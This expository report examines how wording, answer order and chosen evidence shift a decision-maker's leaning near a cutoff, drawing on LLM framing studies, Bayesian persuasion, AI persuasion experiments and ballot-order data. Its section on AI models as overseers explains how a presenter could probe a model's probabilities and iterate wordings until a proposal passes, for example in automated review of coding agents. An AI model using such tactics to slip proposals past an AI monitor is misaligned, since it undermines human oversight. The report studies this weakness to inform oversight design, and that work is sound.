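Zero-risk bias is a preference for eliminating one risk completely, even when another option would prevent more harm overall. In the adapted zero-risk problem, Jev chose between two equally costly programmes, one that eliminated a risk and one that prevented more harm overall. It chose the programme that prevented more harm in 99.6% of responses when that programme was listed second, and in 65.6% when it was listed first.

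Reversing the order lowered the average probability of the larger reduction from 0.67 to 0.53. That shift of 0.14 is less than half the size of the one in the original disease problem, but the average started only 0.17 above the cutoff of 0.5. It ended 0.03 above, and variation between identical requests put about a third of the responses below the cutoff.

The table compares the results, averaged over both answer orders except in the last row. The probabilities for the two framing problems are estimated from Jev's confidence scores.

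| Problem | What changed | Answer | Average probability | Share of responses choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, original | Deaths instead of lives saved | Gamble | 5% → 39% | 0% → 3% |
| Framing, adapted | Losses instead of gains | Gamble | 31% → 21% | 0% → 0% |
| Sunk cost, original | Money already spent | Invest | 1% → 6.5% | 0% → 0% |
| Sunk cost, adapted | Money already spent | Invest | 0% → 9% | 0% → 0% |
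| Zero risk, adapted | Order of answers | Zero-risk programme | 33% → 47% | 0.4% → 34.4% |

The sunk-cost shifts look smaller as probabilities than they might on another scale, because probabilities have little room to move near 0% and 100%. In the original sunk-cost problem, earlier spending multiplied the odds of investing by about seven but changed no choices. Reversing the order in the zero-risk problem less than doubled the odds of choosing the zero-risk programme, but it changed 34% of the choices.

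The order of the answers also had no consistent effect. Coming first lowered the probability of the larger reduction in harm but raised that of the gamble in the disease problem about deaths. A user therefore can't correct for order by subtracting a fixed amount from whichever answer comes first.

A wide margin makes a choice harder to reverse but does not make it correct. In another problem, Jev had to choose which was more probable, that a person had a certain occupation or that the person had that occupation and also belonged to an activist group. The second cannot be more probable, because everyone who fits it also fits the first. Jev answered the original problem correctly all 500 times and the adapted one wrongly all 500 times, with an average confidence of about 95% in the wrong answer. Reversing the order of the answers changed none of these choices. Imperatrice and colleagues then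 collected 15,000 responses to 30 similar problems, and 54% were wrong. In two of those problems, Jev was always right when the answers were in one order and always wrong when they were reversed.

### When software applies a different cutoff

Software that uses Jev can act on the probability as well as the choice. Imperatrice and colleagues give the example of a customer-service system that handles a request automatically if the probability is at least 80% and otherwise passes it to a person. A fall from 83% to 77% would send the request to a person, even though Jev's preferred answer is the same.

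With this cutoff, the system would act automatically on nearly every response to the disease problem when the wording mentioned lives saved, and refer nearly every response to a person when it mentioned deaths. The certain programme had a probability of about 95% under the first wording and about 61% under the second. The same shift that changed 3% of the choices would change almost all of the system's actions. The system would still act automatically on the sunk-cost decisions with a cutoff of 80%, but it would probably refer most of them to a person with a cutoff of 95%, since the probability of rejecting the investment fell from 99% to 93.5% in the original problem.

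A small shift in a graded answer can also go unnoticed until software applies a cutoff. Jev recommended a sentence for shoplifting, on a scale from 3 to 9 months, after reading the total of two dice. The average was 6.25 months after a total of 3 and 6.55 months after a total of 9. That difference of 0.3 months is small compared with an earlier experiment, in which people's sentences differed by about two and a half months. But if software applied a cutoff at 6.5 months, Jev's two averages would fall on opposite sides of it.

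### What Jev's probabilities can tell us

These results come from one model, and most of the problems had only one original and one adapted version. Hundreds of repetitions measure Jev's response to a particular text precisely, but they give little evidence of how it would respond to other texts of the same kind. The researchers also tested the original and adapted versions in separate runs, so they cannot rule out that the service changed between runs.

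Jev's probability may not resemble a human leaning either. TypeSafe trains Jev to give probabilities that match outcomes across many cases, so answers with a probability of 80% should be right about 80% of the time. A choice between two imaginary disease programmes has no outcome to check, so it is unclear what a probability of 39% for the gamble means.

Still, one model is enough to show that a verdict can stay the same while the leaning changes. We can't infer from it how often this happens in other models, let alone in people.

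### Language models and paired descriptions

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, asked 82 models to imagine a vote by all of humanity between options A and B, described in two ways. In the first description, anyone who chooses A survives, and anyone who chooses B dies if fewer than half choose B. In the second, those who choose B die if more than half choose A, and everyone survives if more than half choose B. The models chose B in 4.3% of responses to the first description and 68.8% of responses to the second.

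The two descriptions are logically equivalent, as Wang and Zhang claim, only if the reader fills in some gaps. The second description omits what happens to people who choose A if A wins. They presumably survive, but only the first description guarantees it. The second also omits an exact tie, which the first covers by making B fatal only below half. Wang and Zhang supply these missing outcomes when they check that the descriptions are equivalent. Some of the 64.5-point difference may therefore come from missing information, the same objection Mandel raised to the disease problem.

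The researchers did not record probabilities, so it is unclear whether the shift was large or the margins were narrow. The effect varied widely between model families. Mistral's models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while DeepSeek's went from choosing it 25% of the time to 35%, an increase that could be due to chance. The effect was smaller in responses with visible reasoning, where B rose from 0.3% to 25.4%, than in the rest, where it rose from 5.4% to 81.1%. The researchers did not randomly assign models to reason visibly, so other differences between the models might explain this.

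In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured leanings as well as verdicts. They gave three small language models moral dilemmas, medical emergencies, court cases and conflicts between personal obligations. Each model answered every question ten times, and the majority answer counted as its verdict. Other language models then rewrote the scenario or the options to favour the answer the tested model had not chosen, as a presenter might do to overturn a decision. The rewriting changed 22% to 32% of verdicts, depending on the model.

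Ordinary paraphrases also changed many verdicts, so only part of this is due to framing:

| What the rewriting emphasised | Verdicts changed | Changed by a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Particular values, such as security | 36–47% | 18–22% |
| Short-term or long-term consequences | 23–38% | 16–23% |
| Vivid detail | 9–17% | 11–19% |

For two of the models, the answers often shifted substantially without changing the verdict. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of the ten answers that went to each option moved by at least 15 percentage points in 40% of cases, but the verdict changed as well in only 23%. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 34% and 21%. Counting only changed verdicts would therefore miss about two in five of the large movements. In another 9% of cases, Qwen's verdict changed after a smaller movement, presumably because the share was already close to the cutoff. With only ten answers per question,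 some of these movements are due to chance.

The rewriting also sometimes changed the facts. In one original scenario, a disaster "might" destroy human civilisation. In the rewritten version, the disaster is "certain and absolute", yet Hwang and colleagues present this rewrite as an example with a perfect quality score. A model that changed its verdict between the two versions could have been responding to the higher risk.

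### A result that seems to point the other way

Chun and Elkins found that adding emotional pleas to loan applications, requests for urgent medical care and appeals against grades had almost no effect on the decisions of eight language models. Compared with neutral text of about the same length, the pleas changed the approval rate by −0.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.4).

This does not contradict the other results, because explicit rules settled nearly all of these cases. In one, the lender required a credit score of at least 680, and the applicant's was 672. That is close to the lender's threshold, but a model that applied the rule would have a leaning far below its own cutoff. When the researchers changed the decisive facts, the models gave the correct new decision in at least 97% of responses in four of the financial and medical cases.

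Chun and Elkins also tested three cases without a clear answer. The average effect was 2.3 points, and chance could explain it. The largest effect came in a case where the models judged whether a student had made "substantial progress". There, the emotional plea raised approvals by 8.2 points, with an interval from −1.5 to 17.9. We would expect this if the case were close, but the evidence is too weak to confirm it.

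The experiment gives good evidence that emotional pleas rarely change clear, rule-bound decisions. But the models returned decisions without probabilities, so the experiment can't show whether the pleas moved the models' leanings without changing their decisions, as earlier spending did with Jev, or had no effect on the leanings at all.

### When an AI model is the overseer

An organisation that tests an AI decision model only on clear cases may overestimate the model's resistance to framing. Suppose a company uses such a model to approve payments, and a favourable description raises the probability of approval by 0.14. If every test case has a probability below 0.2 or above 0.8, the description will change no verdicts at a cutoff of 0.5. In ordinary use, it will turn a rejection into an approval whenever the original probability is between 0.36 and 0.5. If 100 of the next 1,000 payments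 fall in that range, favourable descriptions will reverse 100 decisions, even though the test showed no reversals.

A reversal by an AI overseer is also easier to repeat than one by a person. Every copy of a model has the same tendencies, so if its decisions vary little at random, a description that works once will probably work again. People differ more, and a description that persuades one person may not persuade another.

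A presenter who can query the model in advance has a further advantage if it returns probabilities. The presenter can see that one wording raised the probability of approval from 0.30 to 0.36 and another raised it to 0.41, and can build on the changes that help until the proposal passes. If the model returned only yes or no, the presenter would learn nothing from a new description until the verdict changed. The probabilities that let an auditor detect a hidden shift could therefore also help a presenter create one. This matters especially when the presenter is a program, as in automated review of coding agents.

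## A prosecutor, a judge and the choice of what to show

Presenters often control which facts the overseer has, as well as how those facts are worded. They may decide which tests to run, which documents to attach and which questions to ask an expert. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) models this kind of influence. In its main example, a prosecutor gets a fully rational judge to convict 60% of defendants, although both know that only 30% are guilty.

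### How the prosecutor reaches 60%

The judge wants to reach the right verdict and considers convicting an innocent defendant as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely. Before the investigation, she and the prosecutor both put the chance of guilt at 30%. In this report's terms, the judge is the overseer, the probability she assigns to guilt is the leaning, and the cutoff is 0.5.

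The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He designs the investigation, for instance by deciding which forensic tests to order, and the law requires him to report the full result. The judge knows what he chose and why.

Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor gets more convictions from an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and incriminates the innocent with probability 3/7. Of 1,000 defendants, 300 are guilty and 700 are innocent, so this investigation incriminates all 300 of the guilty and 300 of the innocent. Half of the incriminated defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict all 600. The other 400 are certainly innocent, and she acquits them.

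The figure of 3/7 follows from Bayes's rule. If the investigation incriminates an innocent defendant with probability q, the judge's belief after an incriminating result is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q).

This is at least 0.5 when 0.7q is at most 0.3, so q can be at most 3/7. With a larger q, an incriminating result would be too weak to justify a conviction, and the judge would acquit everyone.

The judge gains nothing from this investigation. She is right about 700 of the 1,000 defendants, the 300 guilty ones she convicts and the 400 innocent ones she acquits. She would have been right about just as many if she had acquitted everyone without seeing any evidence. A company seeking approval for an AI system would be in the prosecutor's position if it could choose a safety test that all safe systems and 3 in 7 unsafe ones pass.

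### Why belief ends exactly at the cutoff

An investigation can raise or lower a rational judge's belief, but the average of her belief over all possible results must equal her initial belief. Here the average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Each conviction needs a belief of at least 0.5, so the prosecutor can obtain convictions in at most 0.3 / 0.5 = 60% of cases. If every incriminating result left the judge 75% sure, she would convict only 40% of defendants, and the extra certainty would not change any verdict. Any suspicion that remained after an acquittal would also reduce the number of possible convictions, so under the best design no guilty defendant is cleared.

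This works because the prosecutor's payoff jumps from 0 to 1 at the cutoff. The judge starts out believing there is a 30% chance of guilt and would acquit without further evidence, so the prosecutor loses nothing when a result lowers her belief to 0, and he wins a conviction when a result raises it to 50%. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a presenter can almost always gain from designing the evidence if the overseer has a limited number of options and there is some information the presenter would want to share.

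A well-designed investigation can produce real evidence, so it can change the verdict even when the judge's initial belief is far from the cutoff, which a small framing shift cannot do. If the judge initially thought guilt only 10% likely, the prosecutor could still get a conviction 20% of the time. A higher cutoff restricts the prosecutor much more. If the judge initially thought guilt 30% likely but had to be 90% sure to convict, the prosecutor could get convictions in at most a third of cases, hardly more than the 30% he would get by revealing the truth.

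### When the payoff rises in a straight line

Suppose the judge instead imposed a fine of £1,000 multiplied by her belief in the defendant's guilt, and the prosecutor wanted the fines to be as large as possible. With no investigation, every fine would be £300. An investigation that revealed the truth would lead to fines of £1,000 in 30% of cases and nothing in the rest. The design with 3/7 would lead to fines of £500 in 60% of cases and nothing in the rest. The average fine is £300 under all three, so the prosecutor gains nothing by designing the evidence. This is because his payoff is proportional to the judge's belief, and her average belief is fixed.

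Kamenica and Gentzkow find a similar result when a lobbyist funds a study to influence a politician, who then chooses a policy on a continuous scale. The lobbyist's ideal policy is a weighted average of the socially best policy and a fixed extreme. The lobbyist should fund a study that reveals everything if the socially best policy has more than half the weight, and no study if it has less. At exactly half, every study has the same value to the lobbyist. A partly revealing study like the prosecutor's is therefore never better for the lobbyist than the better of these two options.

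The prosecutor's advantage also shrinks if he is unsure where the cutoff is. Suppose he thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Raising the judge's belief to 0.5 would then lead to a conviction only half the time, for an overall conviction rate of 30%. He does best by aiming for 0.6, which raises the overall rate to 50%. If every cutoff from 0 to 1 were equally likely, the chance of conviction would equal the judge's belief, and he would again have nothing to gain. Kamenica and Gentzkow make the same point about a judge with private information, which smooths out the jump in the prosecutor's payoff.

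The model assumes that the prosecutor cannot hide or distort the result. In the United States, the Supreme Court's decision in *Brady v. Maryland* requires prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused. The outcome would be the same if he could withhold results, as long as the judge knew which investigation he had conducted and could verify whatever he reported. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no other form of communication would gain him more against a rational judge, so weaker rules would not help him.

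### Selecting facts and rewording them

Kamenica (2019) defines persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information, and assumes that decision-makers understand how that information came about. A framing shift leaves the facts the same, so a perfectly rational judge would not respond to it. But if a judge does respond to wording, her average belief is no longer fixed, and the presenter can use a favourable description to raise her belief in every case.

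*Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) combines the two kinds of influence. The presenter first chooses a framing, which changes the overseer's initial belief, and the overseer then updates that belief rationally on the evidence. In the paper's example, another prosecutor's investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and half of the innocent ones. (The printed example swaps the guilty and the innocent, but its figures fit this version.) The judge initially thinks guilt 33% likely. An incriminating result raises her belief to 49.6%, so she acquits everyone. If the prosecutor's style of argument raises her initial belief to 33⅓%, the same result brings it to exactly 50%, and she convicts about 66% of defendants.

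A shift of a third of a percentage point has this effect because all the incriminated defendants have the same tiny margin. The investigation creates a large group of close cases, and the wording then reverses them all at once. The original prosecutor's best design has the same weakness, because it leaves the judge with a margin of zero. A defence lawyer who lowered the judge's belief even slightly would turn all 600 convictions into acquittals. If the prosecutor aimed for a belief of 55% instead, he would get 545 convictions, and they would survive a small unfavourable shift.

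Dütting and colleagues prove that such jumps are common when the presenter cannot change the evidence. A small error in predicting how a framing will affect the overseer can then leave the presenter much worse off. If the presenter can adapt the evidence to the framing, the loss is only proportional to the error.

### Searching through many wordings

A presenter with a language model can write hundreds of descriptions of the same proposal and submit the best one. Suppose each wording shifts the leaning by a random amount drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so that a wording picked at random would help about as often as it hurt. The table shows the average shift from the best of several independent wordings. It also shows the share of all verdicts that the presenter could change from rejection to approval if leanings were normally distributed,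 centred on the cutoff, with a standard deviation of 1.

| Wordings tried | Average shift from the best one | Verdicts within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 0.15 | 6% |
| 100 | 0.25 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 13% |

The best of 100 wordings would raise the approval rate from 50% to about 60%. Going from 10 wordings to 1,000 would only about double the shift.

These figures are probably too high, because different wordings of one proposal are similar. If the shifts from any two wordings have a correlation of 0.75, most of the variation affects all the wordings equally, and the presenter cannot gain from it by choosing among them. The average advantage of the best of 100 wordings then falls by half, to about 0.125.

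The presenter must also predict which wording will work best. If the predictions correlate at 0.5 with the actual differences between wordings, the gain halves again, to about 0.06. The presenter could then reverse only 2.5% of verdicts, a quarter of the original estimate.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tried this kind of search on real people in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. Other models then wrote at least 12 replies at each turn of a political conversation, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made open models 2.32 points more persuasive on a 100-point scale of agreement. Frontier models gained only 0.63 points, perhaps because their replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

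If people's agreement had a standard deviation of 25 points, the two gains would be shifts of about 0.09 and 0.03 standard deviations, enough to change roughly 4% and 1% of verdicts in the example above. These shifts would not be due to framing alone, because with the open models, the chosen replies also contained more factual claims, and a smaller share of those claims were accurate.

Better predictions may be fairly easy to obtain. Dütting and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 how a clothing company's slogan and product description would affect customers' beliefs about its products, and its estimates were very close to the average judgement of 55 people. They made this comparison for only one description, so we can't tell how well the model would rank a hundred similar ones.

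### How persuasive AI systems are

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared frontier AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated the policy again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The more skilled human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000, and the researchers paid debating champions to research the issues in advance.

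The AI systems raised agreement by about 13 points compared with the control group, more than any group of people did:

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

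Most of the AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they supply. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, the systems' lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and their factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The 13 points are therefore a poor estimate of what a presenter could achieve by rewording a fixed set of facts.

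The AI systems also moved more people across the midpoint of the scale. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people. The overall difference was 16.5 percentage points, about what we would expect from the number of opponents near the midpoint. For people whose initial agreement was at the 25th percentile, talking to an AI raised agreement by 8.7 points more than talking to a person did. If opponents' ratings were spread evenly between 0 and 50, an extra shift of that size would carry about 17% of them past 50. The ratings were probably not spread so evenly, so the close match may be partly luck.

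In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional fundraiser. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers by 7 pence. Much of the AI's lead came from larger gifts. The AI increased the share of people who donated by only 6 percentage points more than the fundraisers did, but donors who talked to the AI gave 13 pence more on average. The yes-or-no decision to donate may have changed less because many people had a firm view about it.

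These effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants from the first three experiments 5 to 10 months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. Fading gives little protection to an overseer who decides immediately after reading a proposal, because the approval may stand long after the shift has worn off.

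An overseer who reads a proposal and cannot question the presenter would probably be persuaded less than someone in a conversation. In the 2025 experiments with 76,977 people, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a 200-word message from GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 changed agreement by about 7 points, while conversations with the same models were 41% to 52% more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence produced a change of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was simply told to be persuasive. But under that instruction, 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

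AI advice does not always change decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Discussing the decision with ChatGPT or another person did not change how much they gave. The stakes were much higher than £1, and participants knew whether their adviser was an AI. But each group had only about 150 people, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect smaller than 0.3 standard deviations, about the average size of a framing effect.

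AI can also affect decisions when nobody is using it to persuade. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 people each completed ten of 30 decision tasks, and ordinary AI chat moved their choices closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. If the choices gather near a cutoff, a presenter will have more close cases to exploit.

### Whether overseers discount a known interest

An overseer who knows that a presenter tried 100 wordings could raise the cutoff by 0.25, which would cancel the presenter's average advantage in the example above. But the overseer would then also reject about 10% of the proposals from honest presenters who submitted their first draft, because those proposals cleared the original cutoff by less than 0.25. The overseer would also need to know how many wordings each presenter had tried.

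People do not seem to make such corrections reliably. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer difficult two-choice questions and then discuss five of them with an adviser. In the first four discussions, some AI advisers always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. The researchers used the fifth discussion to measure how much the adviser's record affected its influence.

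When participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, advisers with a good record persuaded them 67% of the time and advisers with a bad record 21%. Without that feedback, advisers with a good record persuaded them 38% of the time and advisers with a bad record 48%. Overseers often lack this feedback too. Someone who rejects a safe proposal may never find out it was safe, and the harm from a bad approval may take years to appear.

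Participants had to judge the advisers from experience, so the experiment does not show how they would have responded to a warning about an adviser's motives. Without a warning, they would have had to notice the false claims themselves, which is difficult. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 persuasion experiments found almost no relation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up.

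Jones and colleagues also found that advisers were more persuasive when they argued for the truth, but only if the participant was already confident in an answer. They found no such advantage among participants who were unsure, and therefore close to the cutoff between the two answers.

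## Ballot order and elections won by less than its effect

Elections are one of the few settings where researchers can compare a presentation effect with the margins of real decisions. Officials publish the margin of each contest, and in some places they also vary the order of names on the ballot, so researchers can measure the advantage of being listed first. Here the electorate is the overseer, and its leaning is a candidate's share of the vote. When officials rotate the names or draw them by lot, the order carries no information about the candidates, so any effect it has is a framing shift.

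### New York City's rotated ballots

Koppell and Steen (2004), in *The Effects of Ballot Position on Election Outcomes*, studied the 1998 Democratic primary in New York City, in which the party's voters chose its candidates for 79 positions. The city rotates the order of names from one precinct to the next, so each candidate comes first in nearly the same number of precincts. The primary covered 5,616 precincts, with about 80 voters in each. The rotation is not strictly random, but a precinct's politics are unlikely to depend on its number.

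Koppell and Steen counted votes by position instead of by candidate. If order made no difference, the first name in a four-candidate contest would get 25% of the vote across all the precincts, whoever the candidates were. In the contest for governor, it got 27.3%. The first name did better than an equal share in 71 of the 79 contests. Its advantage ranged from 1.6 to 2.3 percentage points in the four statewide contests and had a median of 3.6 points in the 75 local ones.

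In seven contests, the advantage of being listed first was larger than the winner's margin. In one of them, for a seat in Congress, Anthony Weiner beat Melinda Katz by 1.1 points, and being listed first was worth about 2.1. Katz led 3,575 votes to 3,282 on the ballots listing her first, and Weiner led 3,729 to 3,110 on those listing him first. Koppell and Steen think Katz would probably have won if she had been first on every ballot.

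The figure of seven could be too high or too low. Estimates for single local contests are noisy, ranging from −10.6 to 11.4 points, and an overestimate is more likely to exceed the margin. The advantage was statistically significant in only two of the seven, although the test was strict because it treated each precinct as a single vote. But in a two-candidate contest, every vote one candidate gains from being listed first is a vote the other loses. An advantage of 3.6 points can therefore overturn a lead of up to 7.2 points, so comparing the advantage with the margin probably misses some close contests.

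A fixed order also changes the winner only if it favours the runner-up. Most of New York State chose one order by lot and used it on every ballot. If New York City had done the same, the runner-up would have been listed first in about three of the seven contests on average, because five had two candidates, one had three and one had four.

The study began as research for a lawsuit against these lotteries. The plaintiff, G. Oliver Koppell, had lost the 1998 primary for attorney general and was the father of one author and father-in-law of the other. The court upheld the lotteries. The authors' interest in the case is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere, and researchers have since found effects of similar size in California.

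### Why prominent candidates gain less

California draws a random alphabet for each election and uses it to order the names. For statewide contests, officials then rotate the order through the state's 80 Assembly districts. Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, used results from 1978 to 2002 to estimate how many percentage points candidates gained from coming first:

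| Candidates | General elections | Primaries |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.05 | 1.89 |
| Republicans | −0.06 | 2.16 |
| Nonpartisan | 1.95 | 3.44 |

For the two major parties in general elections, the estimates are accurate to within about a percentage point, so ballot order could still have a small effect. In primaries, Ho and Imai calculate that a different order might have changed the winner in as many as 12% of contests. In New York City, the seven contests won by less than the effect of ballot order were 9% of the total.

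Ho and Imai attribute the pattern to the effort of reading about each candidate. A voter who knows little about the candidates may stop at the first acceptable name. In a general election, most voters can rely on the party label, but in a primary all the candidates have the same one. Well-known candidates should also gain less from being listed first, because more voters have decided before they see the ballot. In this report's terms, those voters' margins are too wide for the order of names to overcome.

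To estimate how many voters the order would have to influence, suppose a share u of voters choose the first name, whoever it is, and the rest ignore the order. With n candidates, the first name's advantage over an equal share is u × (1 − 1/n). The 2.3 points in New York's contest for governor imply that about 3% of voters chose the first name because of its position. An advantage of 3.6 points in a local contest with two candidates implies about 7%.

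*Alphabet Soup* (Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard, 2025) covers the largest set of contests, about 29,000 local elections in California between 1995 and 2021. Being listed first added 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points to a candidate's share of the vote. The effect was largest for little-noticed offices such as treasurer, clerk and school board member, and smaller and not statistically significant for mayors. Among non-incumbents, non-white candidates gained 1.9 points and white candidates 1.2, possibly because voters had heard less about the non-white candidates.

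Being listed first on the ballot also raised a candidate's chance of winning by 4.7 to 5.8 percentage points, so roughly one in 20 candidates listed first won but would otherwise have lost. Each extra percentage point of the vote raised the chance of winning by roughly four points, which was possible only because many of these contests were close.

Some published figures are much larger. A study quoted in *A Bayesian take on ballot order effects* (2018) found that moving from last to first adds nearly ten points in judicial and other low-profile contests. Part of the difference arises because that study compares first place with last, while New York's median of 3.6 points is the advantage over an equal share. With two candidates, the first-to-last gap is twice that advantage, so New York's median would become 7.2 points.

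Another large estimate is probably wrong. An earlier analysis of the 2000 presidential election in California found that George W. Bush did about 9.5 points better when listed first than when listed last. Ho and Imai point out that officials made only one random draw and then rotated the names through the districts from north to south, which by chance put Bush first in districts with more registered Republicans. Registration varied with Bush's position in almost the same way as his vote did, though the ballot could not have affected it because voters registered before the election. When Ho and Imai compared first place with all the other positions, the estimated advantage fell to about one point and was not statistically significant. The Center for Civic Design (2025) still gives a figure of ten points in its ballot guidance.

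Being listed first does not help in every contest. Alvarez, Sinclair and Hasen, in *How Much is Enough?*, found little systematic evidence of an advantage in California's 1998 general election. Where order had an effect, it was often very small, and it favoured the last name about as often as the first.

### How a majority vote amplifies a shared shift

A small shift can have a larger effect on a majority's verdict than on any one voter's. Suppose an odd number n of voters decide independently, and each approves a proposal with probability p. The chance that a majority approves is

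P(majority) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. If p is 50%, the chance of a majority is also 50%, however many voters there are. The framing shift of 0.2 from the first section raises each voter's chance of approving from 50% to about 58%, with these results:

| Voters | Chance of a majority before the shift | Chance after the shift |
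|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 58% |
| 3 | 50% | 62% |
| 15 | 50% | 73% |
| 101 | 50% | 95% |
| 1,001 | 50% | over 99.99% |

The expected share of yes votes rises by 8 percentage points in every row, but the random variation around it shrinks as the group grows. The share's standard deviation is about 0.5/√n, or 13 points for 15 voters and 5 points for 101. The shift therefore equals 0.08 / (0.5/√n) = 0.16√n standard deviations, and the chance of a majority is approximately Φ(0.16√n).

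Adding voters cancels out random differences between them, because some lean towards yes on the day and others towards no. It doesn't cancel the effect of a description that everyone reads, because that pushes them all the same way. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed that if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. By the same arithmetic, if a framing makes each voter even slightly more likely to be wrong than right, the majority is almost certain to be wrong. Adding overseers is therefore a poor safeguard against framing if they all read the same proposal, whether they are a panel of experts or an electorate.

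Majority voting protects clear cases from small framing shifts. If each of 15 voters has a 90% chance of approving, an unfavourable shift of 0.2 lowers that to 86%, but the chance of a majority only falls from over 99.99% to 99.96%. A large group behaves almost like an overseer without noise. In the first section's example of 1,000 proposals, noise reduced the number of extra approvals from 25 to about 17. If a large group of equally noisy voters decided each proposal by majority, there would again be about 25 extra approvals.

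Unlike in this model, most voters in real elections have firm preferences, so the order of the names moves the total by 2 to 4 points instead of 8. That is still far more than chance would move it in an electorate as large as the one that chose between Weiner and Katz. With 45,113 independent votes, the standard deviation of a candidate's share would be less than a quarter of a point.

Rotating the names removes this advantage, although name order still influences voters just as much. With two candidates, each name appears first for half the voters, so the two shifts offset each other in the total.

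### The question on Britain's membership of the EU

A referendum has the same structure as an approval, with millions of people answering one question. Officials cannot rotate the question's wording as easily as they can rotate a list of names. In 2015, the British government proposed to ask, "Should the United Kingdom remain a member of the European Union?", with the answers yes and no. The Electoral Commission (2015), the independent body that assesses referendum questions, advised Parliament to add "or leave the European Union" to the question and to replace yes and no with "Remain a member of the European Union" and "Leave the European Union". The government accepted the advice.

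The Commission based its advice on five focus groups, 24 in-depth interviews and 65 shorter ones, all conducted by a research company, and on the views of campaigners, academics and plain-language experts. People found the original question easy to understand, but some thought it was biased because it mentioned only one option and because a yes vote meant keeping things as they were. The Commission concluded that the question was "not significantly leading", but was concerned that people who wanted to leave might not accept a vote to remain as legitimate.

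This research measured whether people thought the question was fair, not whether its wording changed their answers. The complaints were also one-sided. Renwick and Hazell, in *The EU Referendum Bill raises important questions*, note that many public responses echoed a submission by UKIP, which campaigned to leave, while the Labour Party made no official submission. They also doubt that the new question had a neutral effect on the campaign, because "leave" works well in a slogan and "remain" does not.

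Pollsters measured the effect of wording by giving different versions of the question to randomly divided samples. Number Cruncher Politics' *UK EU referendum* reports two such polls from 2015 that compared the yes-or-no question with versions close to the final one. The lead for staying in the EU fell from 18 points to 10 in one poll and from 27 to 18 in the other. Each side's share therefore shifted by about 4 points, though the samples were small and the uncertainty large.

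A third poll, YouGov's *EU referendum wording* (2015), asked half its sample whether the UK should remain an EU member and the other half whether it should leave, so "yes" had opposite meanings. The lead for staying was 7 points when "yes" meant remaining and 8 points when it meant leaving. With just over 2,300 people per version, the poll could have missed a difference of about 5 points between the two leads. The word "yes" probably gave neither side a large advantage, but the poll did not test the answers "remain" and "leave".

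In June 2016, 51.9% of voters chose to leave and 48.1% to remain, a gap of 3.8 points. That is smaller than the change in the lead in the first two polls, but we can't conclude that the original question would have reversed the result. The polls took place about a year before the vote, when many people had thought little about the issue. The vote followed a long and prominent campaign, and the ballot studies suggest that presentation matters least in such contests. The campaign might also have gone differently if the two sides had been called Yes and No.

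## Expert committees and how many of their verdicts are close

Many committees that approve or reject proposals announce their decision but not the vote margin. Researchers can estimate how close these decisions were by giving the same proposals to another committee and counting the disagreements. The organisers of a large machine-learning conference have done this twice. When members vote in public, researchers can count the votes, as they have for the experts who advise the US Food and Drug Administration on new drugs.

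### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS is a leading machine learning conference. Authors submit papers, usually at least three reviewers score each one, and a more senior reviewer called an area chair recommends acceptance or rejection. The authors are the presenters and the committee is the overseer.

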